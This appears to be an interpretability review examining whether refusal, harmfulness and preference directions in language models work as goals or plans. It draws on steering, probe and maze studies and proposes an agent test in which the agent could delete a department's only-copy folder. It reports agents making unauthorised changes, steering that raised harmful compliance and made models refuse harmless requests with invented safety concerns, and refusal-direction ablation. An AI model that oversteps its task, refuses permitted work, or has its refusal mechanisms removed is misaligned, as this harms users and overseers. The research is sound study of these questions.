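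This looks like an intention to refuse that is suppressed at the last moment, and Yin and colleagues describe it that way. But they trained the probe on refusals of harmful requests and normal answers to ordinary ones, so it may detect harmfulness instead. The high score would then mean only that the model still represented the request as harmful while it reasoned. Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness signal behaves similarly in models that comply. A probe trained only on harmful requests, some refused and some answered, would help distinguish the two explanations.

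*A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* (2026) does try to separate such signals, in GPT-OSS-120B, a larger relative of GPT-OSS-20B. It identifies three directions:

- a harmfulness direction, which captures how harmful the request seems before the model starts to reason
- a refusal direction
- a "mismatch" direction, which represents whether the chain of thought fits the prompt.

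Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the model's behaviour smoothly, although strong steering damaged its abilities. The refusal direction separated the examples best but was the least useful for control, because steering along it left the model deliberating endlessly. The mismatch direction affected how far the model relied on its own reasoning. Steering one way along it made the model stop deliberating and answer quickly, while steering the other way made it express self-doubt and reason in loops.

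The study concludes that refusal in this model comes from an interaction between an early impression of harm, the written reasoning, and a mechanism that determines whether the reasoning can override the impression. This process is more complex than a trigger and a response because later steps can reverse the early impression.

This still falls short of planning. The mismatch direction represents whether two pieces of text fit together, which a model could determine without considering what would happen after either answer. The endless deliberation could mean that the refusal direction normally helps the model settle on a decision, or that the steering simply broke the model. Both findings concern the decision whether to answer a single request.

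### What evidence of planning looks like

A study of navigation gives a better idea of what to look for. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B move through small mazes one step at a time. The model saw the whole maze as text, including the walls, its position and the goal square. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly affect its performance, so its success didn't depend on one layout.

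The most relevant mazes contained a key. In one version, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, so the model had to fetch the key first. It did so in every run and always reached the goal. In another version there was no door, and the model picked up the useless key in only 17 percent of runs. The model therefore took a step that helped only later, and usually skipped it when it served no purpose. None of the refusal experiments includes a comparison like this.

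The model wasn't a perfect planner. In the maze without a door, 75 percent of its mistaken moves took it towards the useless key. When two routes were equally short and one had a key on it, the model picked up the key in 67 percent of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned from games that keys usually matter. A learned association can evidently compete with a goal in the same system, so signs of habit in a model's refusals don't rule out a goal.

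Arghal and colleagues also trained probes that could recover a rough map of the maze from the model's activations before it reasoned. The goal on this map was typically less than two squares from its true position. About 58 percent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the recovered map. Some of these matches may be luck, since two of the four possible moves are often equally good, but they suggest that the model was often heading for the goal using an inaccurate map of the maze.

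Another probe predicted the model's upcoming moves all at once. It got the next move right 41.5 percent of the time before reasoning and 66.5 percent afterwards, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Before reasoning, it predicted the next five moves correctly in 7.3 percent of cases, compared with 0.1 percent expected by chance. For sequences of five or more moves, it did better before reasoning than after. Reasoning seems to make the choice of the next step more definite while reducing information about the longer route.

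A linear probe recovered only 39 percent of the squares in mazes of one size, while a more flexible probe recovered 76 percent. If a model's information about a goal isn't stored linearly, looking for a single direction could miss it. The probes also show only what the activations contain, and the model may not use all of it. When the researchers replaced activations with ones from a maze where the goal or the model was elsewhere, the model's moves changed only if they did so at every layer at once and at certain tokens. The behaviour is good evidence of planning, but nobody has yet found the internal state responsible.

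### No test of a plan with several steps

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published test of whether changing a harmfulness or refusal direction alters a plan of several steps. The nearest experiments stop at a single decision or measure something else:

- *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) computes directions at the token where a model decides whether to use a tool. It then removes them at every layer and token, and compares the change in the probability of a call with the effect of removing a random direction.
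- Gupta and colleagues restored the refusal signal in models with tools, but each model only wrote out a call, which the researchers did not execute.
- Lermen, Dziemian and Pimpale (2024), in *Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70B Agents*, did study agents that take several steps, but scored whether the agents completed or refused harmful tasks and not which route they chose.

Neither direction has therefore passed the planning test, and the available evidence suggests that the refusal direction fails it. When Gupta and colleagues restored the refusal direction's signal, only 3 to 9 percent of the unsafe calls turned into safe ones, although a model limited to one call may have had few good alternatives.

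The harmfulness direction is a more promising candidate for an objective because a planner could use a judgement of harm to compare almost any actions. Nobody has tested whether a model does this.

### An agent with a harmful shortcut

A suitable test would use a task that the model has no reason to refuse. Suppose an agent has to free space on a company's server so that a backup can run overnight. The quickest way is to delete another department's large folder, but a note in the folder says that it is the only copy. The agent could instead compress and archive some old log files, which takes more steps. The request is harmless, and the agent can't tell that deleting the folder would do harm until it reads the note.

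Agents do cause this sort of harm. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), 11 models carried out 201 ordinary tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Of the runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8 percent also made a change that nobody had authorised. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, calls runs a "harmful success" when they complete a harmless task but do unintended damage along the way. Many of the failures in the office tasks came from ambiguous instructions, which an agent could have misunderstood. The note in the folder therefore needs to be clear, and the researchers should check that the agent has understood it.

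They would then strengthen the harmfulness direction from the moment the agent reads the note, and compare the effect with that of random directions of the same size. These invented results show why they would have to count more than the deletions:

| Outcome of 100 runs | Deletes the folder | Archives the logs | Stops work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Steering, if the direction triggers refusal | 20 | 30 | 50 |
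| Steering, if the direction guides the choice of route | 20 | 70 | 10 |

Steering prevents 40 deletions in both cases. But in the first case the agent gives up on a harmless task, and in the second it finishes the task another way. Only the second would be evidence of planning.

Two variations would test what the agent does when the usual way of protecting the folder no longer works. In one, the archive is full, so the agent can protect the folder only by asking the folder's owner to move it or by finding other space. In the other, an automatic clean-up will delete the folder if the agent stops work. Refusing is then the harmful option, as in the emergency with bleach and ammonia, so an agent that stops anyway is more likely to have a refusal trigger than an aim to avoid harm.

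If the agent is a reasoning model, the researchers could use Yang and colleagues' design and repeat the steering with the chain of thought held fixed. If the agent changed its route only when it wrote new reasoning, the direction would be working through that reasoning, and the researchers could then check whether the reasoning compares the two routes.

A negative result would be harder to interpret. Jiao and Anderson (2026) found in *Agent Safety From Within* that models built to detect unsafe behaviour represent harmful text and unsafe tool use along nearly perpendicular directions. If chat models do the same, a harmfulness direction computed from written requests might have little effect on an agent that is about to delete a folder. The experiment should therefore also use a direction computed from examples of agents at work.

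Even a positive result would leave open what the direction contributes to the plan. Suppose the agent picks the route with the lowest total cost:

cost = number of steps + weight × estimated harm

Deleting the folder takes 2 steps and has an estimated harm of 1, while archiving takes 6 steps and does no harm. With a weight of 3 on harm, the total is 2 + 3 × 1 = 5 for deletion and 6 for archiving. The agent picks the lower total, so it deletes the folder. Doubling the estimated harm raises the total for deletion to 8, and the agent archives the logs. Doubling the weight has the same effect.

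The estimate is a belief about the folder, whereas the weight determines how much the agent will do to avoid harm, so the weight is much closer to an objective. To find out which one steering has altered, the researchers could ask the agent how harmful the deletion would be. Its answer should change if steering has altered the estimate, but not if it has altered only the weight. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the models' answers to a similar question. So if the direction did change the agent's route, it would most likely be acting as an estimate of harm, like the risk classifier in the hospital planning system, and the researchers would still need to find the weight.

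## A comparison with a direction fitted to the model's choices

Researchers found the refusal and harmfulness directions by sorting requests, either by whether they were harmful or by whether the model refused them. Another way to look for a model's objective is to start from its choices. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) did this in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* with two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They found a direction, which they call a preference vector, that predicts which tasks a model will pick. In Gemma, steering along it also changes which tasks the model picks.

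### From choices to a preference vector

Gilg and colleagues showed the model two tasks at a time and told it to choose one and complete it. The pool contained 6,000 tasks, including ordinary user requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. They then gave each task a utility, a number for how strongly the model favours it, and adjusted these numbers to fit the observed choices:

P(model picks A over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

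Here μ_A and μ_B are the two utilities, and Φ converts their difference into a probability. Equal utilities give 50 percent, and a lead of 1 gives about 84 percent.

Next, they trained a linear probe to predict a task's utility from the activation just after the task. The prompt contains only that one task and doesn't mention a choice, so the probe can't simply detect which of two tasks the model is about to start. On held-out tasks, the probe's predictions had a correlation of about 0.87 with the utilities in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. On topics left out of training, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87.

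A probe could achieve this without finding any preference. Gemma tends to pick mathematics and avoid harmful requests, so a probe that only detected the topic would predict many choices. Gilg and colleagues therefore distinguish descriptive representations from evaluative ones. A system might represent an ice cream as cold, which is descriptive, or as good, which is evaluative. For comparison, they trained a probe on a text encoder, a model that turns text into numbers but makes no choices. This probe predicted the utilities less well than the probes on Gemma and Qwen.

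### Three conditions for an evaluative representation

Gilg and colleagues require three things of an evaluative representation:

- Changing it changes the model's choices.
- Its reading of the same thing changes when the model's preferences change.
- It has the same meaning in very different contexts, so that things with little else in common can all count as good.

To test the first condition, they added the vector to the activations on one task's tokens and subtracted it from those on the other's. In Gemma, the probability of choosing the steered task rose from about 0.01 with the strongest negative push to about 0.99 with the strongest positive one. Random directions had no effect. The pushes were at most 6 percent of the typical length of an activation, so general damage to the model probably doesn't explain the effect. Steering worked about as well when one task was harmful and the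 other harmless.

An earlier report on the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, found a much weaker effect of about 17 percentage points, on pairs where the choice was already close. It used the direction from layer 31, where the probe predicted best, but the later paper found that steering works best at layer 23. A failed steering experiment may therefore only mean that the researchers steered at the wrong layer.

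For the second condition, the researchers changed what the model was told to like. Instructions such as "you adore cheese" shifted both Gemma's choices and the probe's scores, and the two shifts correlated at about 0.95 on tasks about the named subject. In a subtler version, they changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography. The task that matched the changed sentence ranked first out of 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons.

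They also had Gemma play an evil character who enjoys cruelty. They paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics and read the probe after a reply that fulfilled each request. Harmful requests scored 4.52 lower than harmless ones for the default assistant, but 1.15 higher for the evil character. The text encoder's gap shrank from −3.23 to −1.01 but stayed negative. The encoder can respond to instructions, because its scores for true and false statements flipped when the instructions were to lie. The probe's flip on harm therefore probably reflects something in Gemma beyond the wording of the conversation.

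This is the most striking result but not the most secure, because the clean flip occurred only in Gemma and only after the reply. After the user's request in Gemma, and at both positions in Qwen, the gap shrank towards zero without crossing it. The results for cheese and the biographies held in both models.

The evidence for the third condition is that the vector also separates true statements from false ones, although the researchers fitted it only to choices between tasks. In Gemma, the gap between the two was about 1.9 standard deviations, and it reversed to −1.84 when the model played a compulsive liar.

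The vector might instead represent what suits the current character, which would also explain many of these results. A helpful assistant tells the truth and avoids harmful tasks, while a liar or a villain does the reverse. Lampinen and colleagues suspected something similar of their ethics direction, which reversed on "opposite day". In a model that learned by predicting text, it is hard to distinguish what a character wants from what it would plausibly do.

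### What the vector does to refusal

The preference vector also affects refusal. Steering in the positive direction raised Gemma's compliance with a set of harmful requests from 0 to 65 percent. Steering in the negative direction made the model refuse some harmless requests and cite invented safety concerns.

This could mean that the vector is just the refusal direction with its sign reversed. Gilg and colleagues say it isn't, because negative steering does not always produce a refusal, and positive steering at least once made Gemma refuse a task as "beneath it". This argument is fairly thin, and a cosine between the two directions would have helped. They also name Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction as a natural comparison but don't measure how closely it aligns with theirs. We should expect some overlap, because harmful requests are among the tasks that the default assistant picks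 least.

Another experiment suggests that the vector can also influence judgements of wrongdoing. The researchers wrote long business requests that contained an ethical problem, such as a finance chief tipping off a friend about a secret acquisition, and matching versions without the problem. Without steering, Gemma never objected to the innocent versions. When the researchers steered the corresponding passage in these versions in the negative direction, Gemma raised an ethical problem 49 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent when they steered a neutral passage. Making a passage seem bad in general can evidently lead the model to describe it as unethical.

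The most direct comparison would be to measure both directions while the model plays the evil character. If the harmfulness direction is descriptive, it should still mark a request for a bomb as harmful, even as the preference vector starts to score that request above one for a cake. No experiment of this kind appears to have been published.

### Refusal and harmfulness under the same conditions

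The existing experiments allow a rough comparison.

| Condition | Preference vector | Refusal direction | Harmfulness direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing it changes choices | Yes, between two tasks, but only in Gemma | It changes whether the model declines a single request | It changes whether the model declines a single request |
| Its reading changes with preferences | Yes, with instructions and personas | It mostly follows what the model is about to do | Largely unchanged after training to accept harmful requests |
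| It means the same across contexts | It covers many topics, and truth as well as tasks | Refusals of harmless requests have a different direction | It covers only harm, and differs between kinds of harm |

The harmfulness direction fails the second condition because it behaves like a belief, which shouldn't change with the model's preferences. The refusal direction meets the condition only weakly, because researchers read it just before the reply, when it would track the model's decision even if it had nothing to do with the model's preferences. A preference should also apply to options the model doesn't take, and the preference vector scores both the task the model chooses and the one it doesn't.

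Joad and colleagues tested the third condition directly. They compared harmless requests that a model refused with harmless requests that it answered, and the resulting direction had a cosine of only about 0.10 with the usual refusal direction. The usual direction is therefore specific to harmful requests and doesn't represent a general reluctance.

A model might also prefer to avoid a conversation, independently of whether it refuses. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) gave models a way to end conversations. In versions of Qwen3-8B with the refusal direction removed, the rate of leaving without refusing rose from 3 percent to as much as 31 percent. The models seem to find another way out when refusal is blocked, as we would expect if they had a desire to avoid the conversation.

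However, with two of the three ways of leaving, a model could leave without writing a reply, so Ensign and colleagues estimated the rate by multiplying the probability of leaving by the probability of not refusing. Suppose a model leaves 30 percent of the time and refuses 90 percent of the time. The estimate is 0.3 × 0.1, or 3 percent. If the model then stops refusing but leaves as often as before, the estimate rises to 30 percent. The increase may therefore not mean that the models tried to leave more often. The third method was to ask the model whether it wanted to leave, and with this method two of the three altered models left less often than the original. The results do suggest that leaving and refusing have partly different causes.

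### How a score becomes a choice

Gilg and colleagues also looked for the point at which Gemma chooses a task. They took the activation at the end-of-turn marker from a prompt with the same two tasks in the opposite order and copied it into the original prompt. This flipped the choice in about 57 percent of cases. Copying a single layer worked mainly between layers 28 and 34, whereas steering the activations on the tasks themselves worked between layers 17 and 26. Gemma seems to evaluate the tasks first, store a choice at the marker, and then act on it.

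The stored choice depends partly on position and partly on the task. In a smaller set of prompts, copying the activation flipped 84 percent of choices. The rate fell to 31 percent when the researchers replaced both tasks with unrelated ones, but only to 75 percent when they renamed the labels. This result is closer to a comparison of options than anything in the refusal experiments, although Gemma made only a single choice with no later steps.

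Even so, the preference vector does badly on the test of causal necessity. Removing it changed 1 to 2 percent of Gemma's choices, while removing random directions changed about 3 to 25 percent. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the choice depends on many other directions. They also allow that removing any one direction may be too small a change to affect the choice, but the larger effect of removing random directions counts against this.

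Other directions carry information about preferences too. After Gilg and colleagues removed the vector from the activations, they could train a new probe that predicted held-out utilities almost as well. The new probe did much worse on topics it hadn't been trained on, so the original direction seems to be the most general one. But a second direction tracked the preferences of different personas nearly as well as the first (median correlation 0.55, compared with 0.58). The researchers claim only that a direction with these properties exists, much as Arditi and colleagues did for refusal.

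In Qwen, the probe predicted choices better than in Gemma, but steering along its direction had almost no effect. At a similar strength, the largest swing was 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma, and pushes up to 40 times as strong never produced a swing above 0.17. This was a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, and Qwen routes each token through only some of its components, which may make it harder to steer.

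The preference vector may not be an objective even in Gemma. In the example of the agent freeing space on a server, a plan's overall score depended on the number of steps and on a weight for harm. The vector resembles the overall score, because it gives each option a single value. Steering changes one task's score without changing the criteria the model uses to score tasks. The equivalent of the weight would be whatever makes harmful tasks score low for the assistant and high for the villain, and nobody has located it.

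### Should the reading change with the persona?

The vector can keep the same meaning even when its readings change, just as "favourite" means the same thing for everyone but picks out different foods for different people. Steering along the vector fitted to the default assistant controlled the choices of all six personas on which Gilg and colleagues tested it, moving the probability of picking the steered task from about 0.05 to 0.95 on average. By contrast, when Zhong and Li gave Llama a compliant persona, adding the refusal direction at an early layer no longer restored refusals.

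In open-ended conversation, steering in the positive direction made the evil character more evil, raising its average rating from 3.1 to 4.9, while the assistant's rating stayed at the bottom of the scale. The vector seems to strengthen whatever the current character favours.

An evaluative representation should follow the persona. If the direction's reading had stayed the same while the model's choices reversed, the direction would have been descriptive. But a preference that a single paragraph of instructions can reverse is a serious problem for the claim that the model as a whole has a stable objective of avoiding harm.

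The problem is smaller if the objective belongs to the persona. Gilg and colleagues checked whether the personas share an underlying set of preferences, as they might if one agent were playing all of them. Each probe's predictions leaned towards the persona it was trained on, and they did not lean towards the assistant more than towards several other personas. This counts against a hidden assistant beneath the personas, but not against other kinds of shared aim.

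Transfer between personas also has limits. The evil character's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's and +0.24 with the assistant's probe's predictions. The probe did better than expected but accounted for only about 6 percent of the variation. The earlier report found −0.16 for a character with the same name and a very similar description. In a version of Qwen fine-tuned to be sadistic, transfer was about zero in both directions (−0.10 and +0.05). Fine-tuning doesn't always prevent transfer, since a probe from the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B did work on 11 versions trained to have different characters. The sadistic model may have acquired separate preferences, or Qwen, the larger model, may keep its personas more separate to begin with.

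A direction's reading can also stay the same across personas. *The Pain Axis* (2026) studies a direction that responds to harm aimed at the model, and such harm scored between +0.57 and +0.60 under every assigned identity. This stability doesn't settle whether the direction belongs to the network or to the persona that is speaking, because a model told to play a character may not represent itself as that character.

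### Valence and value

Other studies in 2026 looked for internal states that represent things as good or bad. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) had models write about two meaningless "zones". They then had each model process the same text again, steering it along a direction for pleasant or unpleasant states during the passages about one zone. They switched the steering off before asking the model to choose a zone. The text was identical in every condition, so only the model's stored calculations could affect its choice. In five of seven models, positive steering made the model favour the steered zone and negative steering made the model avoid it. The effect was weak or inconsistent in Qwen3-32B and in Gemma-3-27B, the model in which the preference vector worked so well.

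In OLMo-2-32B, the effect was nearly absent before chat training and emerged mainly during preference optimisation, although the valence direction hardly changed. Refusal seems to have developed similarly, with later training connecting an existing representation to behaviour.

Berg and Kaiser also gave OLMo a tool that removed the steering. The model used it on about 35 percent of turns under strong negative steering, compared with about 7 percent under random steering and 4 to 5 percent under positive steering. Acting to end a state is much closer to the behavior a desire should produce than anything researchers have observed with the refusal direction. But the model did not seek out positive steering more often than it did when no steering was imposed. The valence in the main experiment also seems to attach to the zone itself, because steering passages about another visitor changed the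 model's own choice just as much.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, tested a direction that separates good from bad outcomes in a maze. In Qwen3-4B, steering along it changed 3.8 percent of actions, while random directions changed at most 1 percent. Removing it hardly weakened the model's normal response to news of a good or bad outcome. After reinforcement learning on the maze, removing similar directions at three layers reduced that response by 19 percent, compared with 2 percent before training. Training can therefore make a model depend more on a direction it already has. The reading along the direction also varied with whether the model had been told about the outcome in advance, so it didn't measure only how good the outcome was.

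The maze came from *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, which describes a direction that estimates how well a system is doing relative to its goals. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found a similar signal in Qwen3-8B using a game where the player has to guess a hidden rule. They compared activations before and after the player's text satisfied the rule. On mathematics problems, steering towards low value made the model reconsider its approach more often, and steering towards high value made it persist.

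Unlike the preference vector in Gemma, the value axis did not control which option the model picked. Raising an option's value in the prompt did not make the model choose it more often. Jiang and colleagues interpret the axis as confidence that the current approach will succeed, which makes it more like a belief about progress than a desire. Progress requires a goal, so the axis depends on one that the model represents elsewhere or takes from the prompt.
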